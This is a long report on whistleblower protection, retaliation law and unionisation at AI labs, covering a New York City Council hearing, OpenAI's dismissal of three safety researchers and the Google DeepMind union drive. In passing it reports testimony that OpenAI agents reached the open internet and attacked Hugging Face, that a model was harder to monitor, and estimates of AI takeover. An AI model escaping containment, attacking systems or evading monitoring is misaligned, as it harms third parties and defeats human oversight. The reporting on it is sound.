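The New York City Council held a hearing on 5 October while considering ten AI bills. Stan (2026), in *‘More likely than not that humanity loses control’*, reports that Coxon testified voluntarily. Daniel Kokotajlo and Alex Turner, a former Google DeepMind researcher, testified under subpoena. A subpoena can help a witness who has signed an NDA, because courts generally won't enforce a contract against compelled testimony. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta sent staff. SpaceXAI stayed away despite a subpoena, and Council Speaker Julie Menin planned to go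 to court over its absence.

Coxon told the council that humanity would probably lose control of AI on the current path, and that extinction could follow. Turner put the chance of an AI takeover at about one in three. One of the bills, which Menin sponsors, would give whistleblowers part of the fines that AI companies pay, according to The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026).

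### Whether Coxon was a whistleblower

Axios called Coxon a whistleblower in a headline, and *NYC Council hearing to put AI risks in the spotlight* (Chen, 2026) describes all three former researchers that way. Coxon was certainly a former insider warning of a danger that legislators and voters may be able to stop, but it is less clear that he disclosed anything. AI executives had said publicly for years that the technology might cause human extinction, and Anthropic warned of "existential risks to humanity" in the filing for its stock market listing. Coxon also said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of its competitors.

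Under British case law, a protected disclosure must contain information with enough specific facts to suggest wrongdoing or danger. In a judge's well-known example, a nurse who says that nobody has cleaned the wards for two weeks is giving information, but if she says only that the hospital is breaking safety rules, she is making an allegation.

Coxon's resignation post was mostly a warning, which is closer to worker contestation than to whistleblowing. His claim about what executives say in private was a disclosure, though a vague one. At the hearing, he said that AI now writes most of the code at the labs and that staff no longer check it very carefully. This is information about a hidden danger, so his testimony is closer to whistleblowing than his resignation post was.

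The other two witnesses also gave specific facts. Kokotajlo said that OpenAI took days to find out that its agents had reached the open internet and attacked Hugging Face. Turner said he had sent the head of Google DeepMind 25 pages of proposed terms and oversight measures for a Pentagon contract, and that Google signed the contract while senior policy staff were still reviewing his proposals.

### What publicity achieves, and what it costs

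Publicity is most useful when no official has the power to act. Within three days, Coxon had persuaded dozens of legislators to discuss new laws. The heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceXAI also agreed within days that AI development needed to slow down, according to ABC News' *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council* (2026), an Associated Press report. But ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reports that by November Anthropic was developing its systems twice as quickly as the year before.

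A Californian lab employee who goes to the press gives up most of the legal protection they might have had by reporting to the Attorney General. Coxon had already resigned, so Anthropic could not dismiss him, but he still had to avoid revealing trade secrets or breaking any confidentiality agreement. Google DeepMind researchers have asked to be free to discuss AI risks publicly despite their NDAs (The A.V. Club, *NDA-bound Google researchers want freedom to publicly discuss AI risks*). Testifying to legislators is often safer. In New York, section 740 covers testimony to an elected local body such as the City Council, although employees must usually try to alert a supervisor first.

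People who avoid revealing secrets tend to speak in general terms, which gives officials little to investigate. Dinesh Thakur gave the FDA documents that inspectors could compare with Ranbaxy's records. Nobody can check an estimate of the probability of human extinction this way, but an investigator could ask a lab for its code-review logs, or ask OpenAI when it first learned of the Hugging Face attack.

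General warnings are also easier to dismiss as alarmism. One senior House Democrat told Solender anonymously that Coxon was wrong and that people who make such extreme predictions usually undermine their own credibility. President Trump has called fears about AI a "hoax". The writer Cal Newport recalls in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay* that in 2023 a former OpenAI engineer was certain the company was months away from runaway self-improvement. When such a prediction fails, the next person to give a warning is harder to believe, even with better evidence.

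Graham's estimate was alarming too, but other scientists could repeat his calculation. AI researchers can't yet produce a repeatable estimate of the risk of human extinction, but they can produce one for narrower dangers, such as how often a model escapes a test environment. Employees don't have to publish those figures themselves. Menin invited lab staff to speak to the council confidentially as well as on the record, and a legislator who has the details can question the company in public without naming the source.

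## Retaliation: what it costs and how it is proved

Workers whose employers punish them for whistleblowing usually have to sue to recover anything. *Whistle-Blowers’ Experiences in Fraud Litigation against Pharmaceutical Companies* (Kesselheim, Studdert and Mello, 2010) gives the fullest account of this experience in the drug industry, based on interviews with relators.

### Interviews with 26 relators

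With the Justice Department's help, the researchers identified 17 federal qui tam cases against drug makers that had settled between January 2001 and March 2009. According to Bankhead (2010), the cases recovered more than $6 billion, and the unsealed court records yielded 42 whistleblowers. The researchers interviewed 26 of them, of whom 22 had worked for the company they sued and four were outsiders.

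Eighteen of the 22 employees had first tried to fix the problem internally, by telling a superior, filing a complaint or both. Managers generally denied that anything was wrong and told them to follow orders. Eighteen of the 22 also said that the company had pressured them for complaining. Some kept working there while gathering evidence for investigators, and some wore hidden recorders.

At least eight of the 26 described devastating financial losses. Six reported divorce, severe marital strain or other family conflict. Thirteen blamed stress for health problems, including shingles, panic attacks and insomnia. The whistleblowers' rewards ranged from $100,000 to $42 million, with a median of $3 million, but they received the money only when the case settled. Most thought the reward was small for the time they had spent and the damage to their careers.

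None of them said the reward had motivated them. Eleven cited their integrity, seven public safety or the good of others, and seven justice. Five wanted to protect themselves, mainly from blame for the fraud. Only six had set out to bring a qui tam suit, and many of the others learned about the option after going to a lawyer about something else, such as unfair treatment at work. This makes their answers about motives easier to believe, although people who have received millions of dollars have an obvious reason to play down the money.

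*New England Journal of Medicine Strays* (2010), a Drug and Device Law Blog post by lawyers who defend drug companies, describes the study as really a summary of conversations with 26 people. That is fair, and the study also leaves out the companies' side. Every case had ended in a settlement, so the sample excludes relators who suffered similar harm and received nothing. It also excludes employees whose managers thanked them and fixed the problem, because they had no reason to sue. The interviews are good evidence of what retaliation does to people, but they don't show how often it happens. Beri and Baker's retaliation figures have a similar weakness, since they come from famous cases.

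Kesselheim and his co-authors wanted fairer rewards, better protection against retaliation and more money for the Justice Department, according to HealthDay's *For Drug Company Whistleblowers, Hardship Often Follows*. That funding matters to relators because faster investigations shorten the time they spend without a career or a reward.

### The steps of a retaliation claim

Under Sarbanes-Oxley, an employee must show that four things are more likely than not:

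1. The employee made a protected report.
2. The employer knew or suspected this.
3. The employer then did something harmful, such as dismissing or demoting the employee.
4. The report was a contributing factor in that decision, meaning that it played some part.

If the employee succeeds, the employer can still win by proving that it would have done the same thing without the report. It must prove this by "clear and convincing evidence", a higher standard than the employee had to meet.

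If a bank dismisses an analyst who has missed three deadlines and has also reported a fraud, the analyst only has to show that the report played a part in the dismissal. The bank must then show that it would have dismissed the analyst for the deadlines alone, perhaps by pointing to other analysts it dismissed for the same reason. But under the False Claims Act, the law that drug-industry employees mostly rely on, many courts require an employee to prove that the dismissal would not have happened without the report.

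Employers rarely write down that they are dismissing someone for whistleblowing, so employees rely on indirect evidence. A dismissal soon after the report helps, as does an explanation that keeps changing, or a colleague who kept their job after doing what the employee was supposedly dismissed for. Sanford Wadler, the chief lawyer of Bio-Rad, which makes laboratory equipment and medical tests, had stronger evidence. In early 2013 he told the board's audit committee that he suspected bribery in China, and Bio-Rad dismissed him that June. It later produced a bad performance review dated April, but computer records showed that the chief executive had created the file in July, after the dismissal. A jury awarded Wadler nearly $11 million in 2017.

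### *Murray v. UBS*

The leading case on the fourth step took far longer. Trevor Murray wrote reports on securities backed by commercial mortgages for clients of the Swiss bank UBS. SEC rules required him to certify that the reports reflected his own views. In December 2011 and January 2012 he told his manager that leaders of the bank's trading desk were pressing him to slant the reports in its favour. The manager, who had recently given him a strong review, then recommended removing him. UBS dismissed him in February 2012, saying it was cutting costs.

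A jury found for Murray in 2017, and the judge awarded him about $900,000 plus legal fees. An appeals court threw out the verdict in 2022 because the judge had not told jurors that they must find "retaliatory intent". In February 2024 the Supreme Court unanimously rejected that requirement. It held that an employee has to prove that the report contributed to the dismissal, but not that the employer acted out of hostility.

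The case then went back to the appeals court, which threw out the verdict a second time in February 2025, by two votes to one. The trial judge had defined a contributing factor as one that "tended to affect in any way" the decision. The majority held that this was too loose, because a report might tend to affect a decision without affecting it. It ordered a new trial, thirteen years after UBS dismissed Murray. Probably few jurors would have decided differently without the words "tended to".

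Murray's Supreme Court victory still helps other employees, including those at AI labs, because it spares them from having to prove their managers' retaliatory intent, which is very hard to do. It did less about the cost of litigation, since few dismissed employees can afford to fight a case for a decade, as a large employer can.

### Choosing a law and meeting its deadline

Dodd-Frank lets people who report securities violations go straight to court if their employer retaliates, and offers them double back pay. But in *Digital Realty v. Somers* (2018), the Supreme Court held unanimously that the Act's definition of a whistleblower covers only those who report to the SEC before the retaliation. Digital Realty had dismissed Paul Somers, an executive, after he told senior managers about suspected violations. He had not contacted the SEC, so Dodd-Frank did not protect him, and he had missed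 the deadline for a Sarbanes-Oxley claim.

The ruling also cost Wadler money, because he had reported only inside Bio-Rad. In 2019 an appeals court removed about $3 million in extra back pay that he had won under Dodd-Frank. It also found a mistake in the Sarbanes-Oxley part of the case, but he kept about $8 million under California law.

*Digital Realty* gives employees a reason to write to the SEC the same day they tell their manager, even if the manager might have fixed the problem within a week. Companies that want employees to report internally first might have been better off if Somers had won.

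| Law | Where the employee files | Deadline after retaliation | Main remedies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sarbanes-Oxley | Labor Department | 180 days | Reinstatement, back pay, other losses |
| Dodd-Frank | Federal court | 6 years, or 3 years after learning the key facts, up to a limit of 10 | Reinstatement, double back pay |
| False Claims Act | Federal court | 3 years | Reinstatement, double back pay, other losses |
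| Section 1831j, US banks | Federal court | 2 years | Reinstatement, damages |
| California, section 1102.5 | State court, or the Labor Commissioner | 3 years in court, 1 year with the Commissioner | Lost pay, damages, penalty of up to $10,000 |
| New York, section 740 | State court | 2 years | Reinstatement, back pay, sometimes punitive damages |

Sarbanes-Oxley, which began protecting Anthropic's employees when the company went public, has the shortest filing deadline. Someone who spends six months negotiating a severance package can lose the claim before seeing a lawyer. After the employee files, the Labor Department investigates, and either side can ask for a hearing before an administrative judge. If the department has not reached a final decision within 180 days, the employee can take the case to federal court, as Murray did.

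### How often employees win

Richard Moberly, a law professor at the University of Nebraska, examined the Labor Department's Sarbanes-Oxley decisions from the law's first three years. He reported in 2007 that employees had won 13 of 361 cases at the investigation stage (3.6%) and 6 of 93 before administrative judges (6.5%). Investigators had rejected many of the complaints on legal grounds, such as a missed deadline, without examining why the company had dismissed the employee. The deadline was then 90 days, and Congress doubled it to 180 in 2010.

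The Labor Department's more recent figures look similar, though they combine cases under more than twenty whistleblower laws. In a typical year, investigators find for the employee in 1–2% of the cases they close. Roughly a fifth end in a settlement, so many more employees get something than formally win. Most settlement terms are confidential, and some settlements are probably worth little more than the lawyer's fee.

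These rates understate an employee's chances if strong cases tend to settle or move to court, and they include some complaints that deserved to fail. Even so, protection from retaliation mostly gives a worker a chance of compensation some years later, so it would be unwise to rely on it. Its main value may be that it makes employers more careful.

### OpenAI dismisses three safety researchers

On 1 October 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. All three worked on safety. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Korbak and Balesni had helped investigate the attack on Hugging Face and that Wang was a programme manager. Korbak was also the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had brought in to examine the attack.

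In its first statement, OpenAI accused them of having "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that a week later the company called the matter a "breach of trust" and denied that the dismissals were about safety concerns or speaking out. OpenAI told NPR that the three had broken its policies more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. It has not publicly identified the information.

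The researchers had published their side on 8 October in a four-page letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies. They said they had dealt with outsiders only as their jobs required, and that Balesni had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. They also denied leaking to The Information, a news site that had reported on 1 September that OpenAI's new Astra model was harder to monitor. They feared the company would use their dismissal to end or restrict METR's access, and said it was frightening their former colleagues into silence.

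On X, each described a different exit conversation. Korbak wrote that OpenAI had told him it was dismissing him for how he communicated with METR, without saying what he had done wrong or putting anything in writing. A security guard then took his badge and walked him out. Balesni said the company no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations, according to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

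OpenAI complained that Wang had accessed an executive's email. She said that the company had once given her access for recruiting and that its IT staff had not removed it when she asked. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch 2026, with Alex Turner and Amber Scorah) adds that, by her account, she had opened one email by accident and reported it within minutes.

Koch and his co-authors also point out that OpenAI dismissed the three employees two days after its president, Greg Brockman, signed the White House accord, which includes a promise to work with an outside auditor or evaluator. They accuse the company of promising to share information with evaluators and then punishing people for doing so. They may be right, but the timing doesn't prove it. A company can be willing to work with evaluators and still limit which documents they get, and those limits matter more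 when the documents contain real secrets.

OpenAI says it remains committed to outside evaluation. It also gave NPR an internal memo in which a research leader "strongly" agreed with the three researchers' recommendations and wrote that the company does not dismiss people for raising concerns. METR declined to comment.

According to reports later in October, OpenAI had checked the researchers' personal phones and found that they used disappearing messages in Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at the safety group Redwood Research. Redwood had investigated the attack alongside METR. Constantin reports that on 29 October twenty House Democrats asked OpenAI what the three had shared, with whom, and why that justified dismissal. They also asked whether it had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to safety groups. They requested answers by 13 November,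 and OpenAI does not appear to have published any.

Disappearing messages are weak evidence of a leak, since many people use them for ordinary privacy. But any messages that would have cleared the researchers may be gone. Any worker who uses disappearing messages could likewise be unable to prove later what they reported and when.

### Applying the steps to the three dismissals

California's section 1102.5 uses the same two-stage test as Sarbanes-Oxley. The state's Supreme Court confirmed in 2022 that courts must apply it, in a case brought by Wallen Lawson, a paint salesman who said his manager had told him to mix unpopular colours wrongly so that the company would not have to buy back unsold tins. SB 53 uses the same test.

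The OpenAI researchers would have little trouble proving two of the steps. Dismissal is a harmful act, and the company knew about their safety work because it had assigned it to them. The fourth step, the contributing factor, looks promising for Korbak and Balesni. If OpenAI told them that it dismissed them because of their contact with safety groups, that is close to an admission. But OpenAI would dispute their account of those conversations, and because nothing was in writing, it would be one side's word against the other's.

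Their biggest difficulty is the first step, because METR and Redwood are private organisations and neither section 1102.5 nor SB 53 lists outside evaluators among the people who can receive a protected report. A leak to The Information would not have counted either. Section 1102.5 also protects employees wrongly suspected of reporting, but only if the employer suspects them of reporting to someone the section covers, such as an official or a manager. It therefore does not protect an employee wrongly suspected of talking to a journalist.

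The researchers would therefore need to point to a report they made to a manager or an official about a suspected violation of law or a catastrophic danger. A warning that OpenAI was breaking its own published safety framework would probably qualify. Neither side has described such a report, though the researchers may well have made one, since they investigated an attack by their own company's models. Their recommendations about monitoring and evaluators mostly concern choices that the law leaves to the company, and they published the letter too late for it to have caused the dismissals.

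If they got past that step, OpenAI would have to disclose much more than it has so far. To prove that it would have dismissed them anyway, it would need to produce the rules it says they broke, evidence that they broke them, and examples of how it treated other employees who did the same. Wang's case would probably depend on the comparison with other employees. A company would have a good defence if it dismissed everyone who opened an executive's email without permission, but not if it usually gave a warning.

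The public evidence is not enough to tell whether OpenAI retaliated. The company may have strong evidence that it is keeping private for legal reasons or to protect its secrets. But the researchers' complaint that they have not been told exactly what they did wrong is serious, and OpenAI could answer it in a private letter.

### When raising concerns is the job

"Talking to METR was my job," Korbak wrote. That should have strengthened his position, but the law has often protected what employees say as part of their job less than concerns they raise outside their duties.

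In the best-known example, Richard Ceballos, a prosecutor in Los Angeles, wrote a memo in 2000 saying that a police officer's sworn statement contained serious errors, and said his superiors then punished him for it. In 2006 the Supreme Court ruled that the constitutional right to free speech does not protect what public employees say as part of their official duties. That right doesn't bind private companies, but courts have applied similar reasoning to them under other laws. In 1996 a federal appeals court rejected a False Claims Act retaliation claim by a manager at a health-care company. Her job included checking compliance with Medicaid's rules, so her warnings had not put the company on notice that she was doing anything more than her job.

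Some newer laws reject this approach. Section 1102.5 protects a report "regardless of whether disclosing the information is part of the employee's job duties", and New York's section 740 has a similar rule. In 2010, in a case brought by an internal auditor at Morgan Stanley, the Labor Department's review board held that Sarbanes-Oxley also covers duty speech. SB 53 doesn't address duty speech, but it covers only people whose job is to manage catastrophic risk, so with duty speech excluded it would protect almost nobody. Federal employees whose main job is to investigate wrongdoing are protected but must meet a higher standard of proof.

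| Law | Does it protect duty speech? |
|---|---|
| Constitutional right to free speech, public employees | No |
| False Claims Act | Some courts have required more than doing the job |
| Federal whistleblower law, government investigators | Yes, with a higher standard of proof |
| Sarbanes-Oxley | Yes, according to the Labor Department |
| California, section 1102.5 | Yes |
| California, SB 53 | Almost certainly |
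| New York, section 740 | Yes |

Employers reasonably worry that a safety tester may write fifty warnings a year, and that if each one is a protected report, any dismissal for poor work will come soon after one. The second stage of the legal test already deals with this, because the company can win by proving that the work was poor. Ganz and Koch want AI laws to protect duty speech explicitly and without a higher standard of proof. That seems right, since a law without this protection would give the least protection to the people who know the most.

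Even explicit protection could leave safety testers uncovered, because most of what they write is findings about a model, and a finding may concern neither a violation nor a danger serious enough to count. Their employer can also say that it objected to how they did the job, not to what they found, and cite a report sent to the wrong mailing list or an unapproved meeting with an evaluator. When an accountant happens to discover a fraud, a court can consider the report separately from the accountant's daily work, but for someone in Korbak's post, reporting findings was the daily work.

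### The "adult mode" dismissal

In January 2026, OpenAI dismissed a senior executive who had opposed its plan for an "adult mode", which would let adults have erotic conversations with ChatGPT. OpenAI said it dismissed her for sexual discrimination, an allegation that she denies and that had nothing to do with safety or how she handled information. Sayidali and colleagues argue that almost nobody in her position can prove retaliation, and that this serves as a warning to everyone still at the company.

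Retaliation would probably be difficult to prove, and the executive would first have to show that her objection was a protected report. If she could, a court would want to know who complained about her, when, and whether the company had dismissed other managers over similar complaints. A genuine complaint of discrimination is a good reason to dismiss someone, and people who oppose their employer's plans can also mistreat colleagues. The public cannot tell whether the company dismissed her over the complaint or over her objection.

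### California's 90-day presumption

California made retaliation easier for employees to prove in January 2024. Under SB 497, courts presume retaliation if an employer punishes someone within 90 days of a protected report. The employer can rebut the presumption with evidence of another reason for the punishment. Ganz and Koch recommend that AI laws include the same rule.

The presumption helps most when an employee has little evidence of retaliation beyond its timing. The 90 days before 1 October began on 3 July, so any protected report the three OpenAI researchers made during the Hugging Face investigation would fall within the period. The presumption doesn't make an unprotected conversation protected. It may also not apply to a warning that only SB 53 protects, because it refers to the Labor Code chapter that includes section 1102.5, and SB 53's whistleblower rules are in a separate chapter.

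An employer that knows about the rule can wait until day 91 to retaliate. Waiting is risky if the company believes someone is leaking secrets, but easy if it only wants to remove a nuisance. The financial penalty is also unlikely to deter an AI lab, because California's maximum of $10,000 per violation, which goes to the employee, is too small for a lab to notice. Ganz and Koch propose fines set as a share of company revenue, along with criminal penalties for responsible managers. Criminal penalties might be a stronger deterrent, but prosecutors would have to prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt and would probably bring very few cases.

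### Unvested equity

Most of the laws in this comparison date from a time when dismissed employees lost mainly a salary. At an AI lab, about half of an engineer's pay may be equity, which the company typically grants in one block and hands over in instalments, often over four years. An employee who leaves normally loses the remaining instalments, called unvested equity, automatically. The company does not need an unusual contract clause to take them back, as OpenAI did in 2024 to threaten equity that people had already earned.

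Ganz and Koch cite self-reported pay figures for Anthropic's engineers that imply equity worth about $245,000 to $317,000 a year. An engineer who loses the job 18 months into a four-year grant would forfeit two and a half years of equity, or roughly $610,000 to $790,000. The loss would be larger if the shares had risen since the grant, as shares in successful AI labs have tended to do.

Courts can order an employer to compensate an employee for retaliation. Ganz and Koch think past cases make it likely that employees could recover lost equity, and perhaps have it doubled under laws that double back pay, but the statutes don't mention equity. They want Congress and the states to add it. Even then, a judge in a case against a private company would have to estimate what its shares were worth on dates when nobody could freely trade them. This is easier at Anthropic now that its shares have a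 public price.

Equity can also keep people quiet even if nobody retaliates or threatens to. An employee whose next equity instalment vests in February has a reason to delay an unwelcome warning until March. Shorter gaps between vesting dates would weaken that incentive at little cost to the employer.

### Employer-sponsored visas

Many AI researchers in the United States are foreign citizens whose right to stay depends on their employer. Those on an H-1B visa, the usual one for skilled workers, generally have at most 60 days after losing a job to find another sponsor, change immigration status or leave the country. An employee who brings a Sarbanes-Oxley claim may have to wait 180 days before going to court, so their right to stay could run out four months before the lawsuit began.

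People can continue a lawsuit from abroad, but meeting lawyers, finding witnesses and testifying are harder. A well-known AI researcher can probably find a new visa sponsor within 60 days, because companies compete fiercely for such people. A junior engineer is less likely to find one, as is anyone whose previous employer has publicly accused them of mishandling secrets. A family's home and the children's schooling may depend on the same visa, and so may an application for permanent residence that the employer has sponsored for years.

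Ganz and Koch propose letting dismissed whistleblowers stay in the country temporarily if there is reasonable cause to believe that the conduct they reported took place. They also want courts to be able to suspend a dismissal early in the case, without an employer's appeal delaying the suspension. Such an order could preserve the employee's salary and visa while the court decides. Some employees who expected to lose their jobs might file a report just to stay in the country, but the reasonable-cause requirement should exclude most of them. The larger obstacle is that only Congress can change immigration law. A state such as California could adopt everything else in the proposal, and its foreign researchers would still have 60 days to stay after losing their jobs.

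## Acting together: unions, petitions and refusals to work

Whistleblower law rarely helps employees who object to something legal, but labour law may help if they object together. They can do so without secret documents, and they share the risk of retaliation.

### Sales quotas at Wells Fargo

Wells Fargo, one of the largest US banks, wanted each customer household to hold eight of its products, such as current accounts and credit cards. Branch staff had daily sales quotas, and managers threatened to dismiss people who missed them. Some staff met the quotas by opening accounts customers had not asked for, as the Los Angeles Times reported in December 2013.

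Other Wells Fargo employees used the bank's ethics line. Bill Bado, a banker in Pennsylvania, told CNN that he refused to open fake accounts and reported the practice in September 2013. The bank dismissed him eight days later, officially for lateness. In 2017 the Labor Department ordered the bank to pay about $5.4 million and rehire a Los Angeles manager who had lost the job in 2010 after reporting suspected fraud to superiors and the ethics line. Lawyers for the bank's independent directors said that year that they had found no pattern of such retaliation, though their review was limited and unfinished.

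The Committee for Better Banks, a group of bank workers backed by the Communications Workers of America, campaigned against the quotas. It began protesting outside bank offices in 2013, and in 2015 it delivered a petition with about 10,000 signatures asking Wells Fargo to drop the quotas, but the bank kept them.

In September 2016 two federal regulators and the city of Los Angeles fined Wells Fargo $185 million. By then the bank had dismissed about 5,300 people, mostly junior staff, for improper sales. Within a week it announced that it would end the sales quotas, and it later estimated that staff might have opened as many as 3.5 million unauthorised accounts. In 2018 the Federal Reserve barred the bank from growing until it improved its controls, and did not lift the restriction until June 2025. The bank paid another $3 billion in 2020 to settle criminal and civil investigations. Its former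 chief executive, John Stumpf, accepted a $17.5 million fine and a lifetime ban from banking.

Staff at a Wells Fargo branch in Albuquerque voted five to three to unionise in December 2023. By late 2025 staff at more than two dozen of the bank's roughly 4,000 branches had done the same. Wells Fargo opposed the unions, saying that employees do better by dealing with it directly. A union at one small branch has little power over a national bank, but if the sales quotas ever come back, it gives staff someone outside the bank to complain to.

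### Gifts to Indian doctors

In 2021, the Federation of Medical and Sales Representatives' Associations of India (FMRAI), a union whose members sell medicines to doctors, petitioned India's Supreme Court to restrict the gifts, trips and other benefits that drug companies give doctors. India's medical ethics rules forbid doctors to accept these benefits but don't bind the companies. FMRAI asked the court to give the industry's voluntary marketing code legal force or to issue binding guidelines.

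In August 2022 FMRAI's lawyer told the judges that India's tax authority had accused the maker of Dolo, a popular fever medicine, of giving doctors benefits worth 10 billion rupees, then about $125 million. The company denied the accusation. The government issued a stricter code in March 2024 that bans gifts to doctors and their families but left enforcement mostly to the industry's own associations. At a hearing in May 2025 the judges suggested that requiring doctors to prescribe generic medicines might solve the problem. The case was still undecided in 2025, four years after the union filed it.

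In both disputes, employees objected to something their managers made them do every day, so their complaint about harm to the public was also a complaint about their jobs. A researcher who thinks a new model could be catastrophic may have no complaint about hours, pay or duties, and US labour law treats such a researcher less favourably.

### What American labour law protects

Section 7 of the National Labor Relations Act of 1935 lets employees of private companies act together for "mutual aid or protection", whether or not they have a union. In 1962 the Supreme Court applied section 7 to seven non-union machinists who had walked out of a freezing workshop. Employees can also appeal to outsiders. The court held in 1978 that section 7 protected a union newsletter criticising the President's veto of a higher minimum wage, because the subject affected its readers as workers.

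The protection is weaker for people who attack what their employer sells. In 1949, television technicians in North Carolina who were in a contract dispute handed out leaflets that called their station's programmes second-rate but didn't mention the dispute. The Supreme Court ruled in 1953 that the station could dismiss them for disloyalty. Lab employees who publicly call a model unsafe would therefore be wise to explain how the issue relates to their own work, for instance by saying that managers have cut testing time or that the model will be used to replace them.

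The Act excludes supervisors, meaning people who use their own judgment to assign work, hire or discipline others. The courts also exclude managers who help set company policy. Job titles don't determine who is excluded. Many people at Anthropic and OpenAI have the title "member of technical staff", and one who leads a team may be a supervisor while a colleague with the same title isn't. The senior researchers with the most influence over a lab are therefore the least likely to be protected.

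Refusing to work is riskier than signing a petition. Staff who strike over working conditions keep their legal protection, although the employer can hire permanent replacements. They usually lose that protection if they stay at work but refuse particular tasks. So an engineer who declines one military project and does everything else may be in a weaker legal position than one who walks out.

### What an employer has to discuss

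A union that wins recognition can make the employer bargain over pay, hours and other conditions of employment, but not over every decision. First National Maintenance, which cleaned nursing homes in New York, ended an unprofitable contract with one home and dismissed the 35 employees it had there, without discussing the decision with their new union. In *First National Maintenance Corp. v. NLRB* (1981) the Supreme Court held that the company didn't have to bargain over the decision, because doing so would burden the business more than it would help labour relations. The company did have to bargain over the effects on staff, such as severance pay.

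The court also mentioned decisions even further removed from compulsory bargaining, including the type and design of a product. A decision to train or release a model seems to be one of these. A union at a lab could ask the company not to release a model, but the company could refuse to discuss it, and a strike to press the demand would probably be unprotected.

More modest demands are more likely to succeed. Many American newspaper contracts let reporters take their names off articles they object to, though the paper can still print the articles. An AI lab's contract could similarly bar the lab from disciplining anyone who declines military work.

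Compulsory bargaining in Britain covers less. If a union wins recognition through the legal procedure, the employer must bargain only over pay, hours and holidays, unless both sides agree to add more. British unions can lawfully strike only over a "trade dispute", which must mainly concern matters such as working conditions or job duties. In 1977 the BBC's technicians threatened to stop the broadcast of a football final to South Africa in protest at apartheid. The Court of Appeal forbade the stoppage because it was not part of a trade dispute. But Lord Denning, one of the judges, suggested that the disagreement might have become one if the union had first demanded a contract term excusing staff from such broadcasts. The wording of a union's demand can therefore decide whether a strike over military AI is legal.

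EU law gives employees' representatives the right to be informed and consulted on decisions likely to change work substantially, but no veto. Germany goes further by giving employees half the seats on the supervisory boards of companies with more than 2,000 staff in the country, although the shareholders' side can break a tie. No American lab has a supervisory board of this kind.

| Demand | Must a unionised US employer bargain over it? | Does compulsory recognition in Britain cover it? |
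|---|---|---|
| Overtime pay for safety testers | Yes, if they are not supervisors | Yes |
| A right to decline military projects | Arguably, as a condition of employment | No |
| Severance pay when AI replaces staff | Yes | Probably, as pay |
| Not training or releasing a model | Almost certainly not | No |

### Google: Project Maven and Project Nimbus

In March 2018 the press revealed that Google was helping the US Defense Department analyse drone footage under Project Maven. In April about 3,000 employees signed an open letter asking the company to leave the project (Belfield 2020, *Activism by the AI Community*). In June Google announced that it would not renew the contract and published AI principles that ruled out weapons. In October it withdrew from bidding for a large Pentagon cloud contract.

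Later that year, Google employees organised against a planned censored search engine for China. Two of them warned that fighting one project after another was "unsustainable ethics whack-a-mole". In February 2025, Google dropped its pledge not to build weapons.

By 2024 Google was much less accommodating. Project Nimbus is a $1.2 billion contract under which Google and Amazon supply cloud computing to the Israeli government. On 16 April 2024 employees from the campaign No Tech for Apartheid held sit-ins at Google's offices in New York and Sunnyvale, California, including the office of the head of its cloud business. They wanted Google to end the contract and to protect Palestinian, Arab and Muslim colleagues from harassment. The police arrested nine people. Google kept the contract and dismissed about 50 employees, 28 of them the day after the sit-ins, saying they had disrupted colleagues'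 work. Organisers said some of those dismissed had only been watching.

Dismissed employees complained to the National Labor Relations Board, which enforces the National Labor Relations Act. The complaint about harassment concerned working conditions, but the demand to drop a customer mostly did not. Since 1939, the Supreme Court has also refused to protect workers who occupy their employer's premises. An open letter like the one over Maven would have given Google a weaker reason to dismiss people, though it might have been easier to ignore.

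### The union drive at Google DeepMind

Few American tech employees have a union. *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 2026) cites government figures showing that unions represent 3.7% of people in computing and mathematical jobs, compared with 10% elsewhere. Google's US staff formed the Alphabet Workers Union in 2021, but it is a minority union: it represents fewer than half the workforce and can't negotiate a collective agreement for everyone. *The Future of Tech Labor* (Sum, Konvicka and colleagues, 2025) draws on interviews with 44 American organisers to describe the obstacles. Unions must win recognition company by company, many staff depend on their employer for a visa, and dismissals of organisers have become more common. Three of the four researchers had worked on union campaigns, so they are sympathetic observers, but their account of US law is standard.

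Organising at Google DeepMind in London started in 2025, when about 300 staff reportedly sought to join the Communication Workers Union (CWU). It sped up after Google agreed a deal with the Pentagon in April 2026. On 5 May staff asked the company to recognise two unions, the CWU and Unite. Nolan (2026) reports in *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts* that recognition would create the first union at a frontier AI lab.

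In a CWU vote, 98% had backed unionising, as Particle News' *Google DeepMind staff in UK vote to unionize over military AI deals* reports. The figure shows how united the union's members were, not how many of DeepMind's staff agreed with them. They wanted:

- an end to US and Israeli military use of Google's AI
- the return of the pledge against weapons and surveillance tools
- an independent ethics body
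- a right to refuse work on moral grounds
- talks about automation that could affect their jobs

The letter gave managers ten working days to respond. Organisers also discussed "research strikes", in which staff would stop work on products such as the Gemini assistant, according to JBizNews' *Google DeepMind UK Staff Move to Unionize*.

On 20 May the company declined to recognise the unions voluntarily but agreed to talks through a public mediation body, according to Alliance News' *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks* (2026). The talks failed, and on 12 November the unions applied to the Central Arbitration Committee, which can order a ballot whose result binds the employer. The bargaining unit would contain roughly 1,000 people, according to Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026), or 1,200 by Steinhorn's count. A CWU official said managers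 had treated the talks as "an administrative box-ticking exercise". Google said it had acted in good faith and listened to both supporters and opponents of the union.

A new British law also gives unions a right to enter workplaces. Stan (2026) reports in *Google opens its UK offices to union recruiters* that Google has agreed to let a third union, Prospect, recruit at its UK offices.

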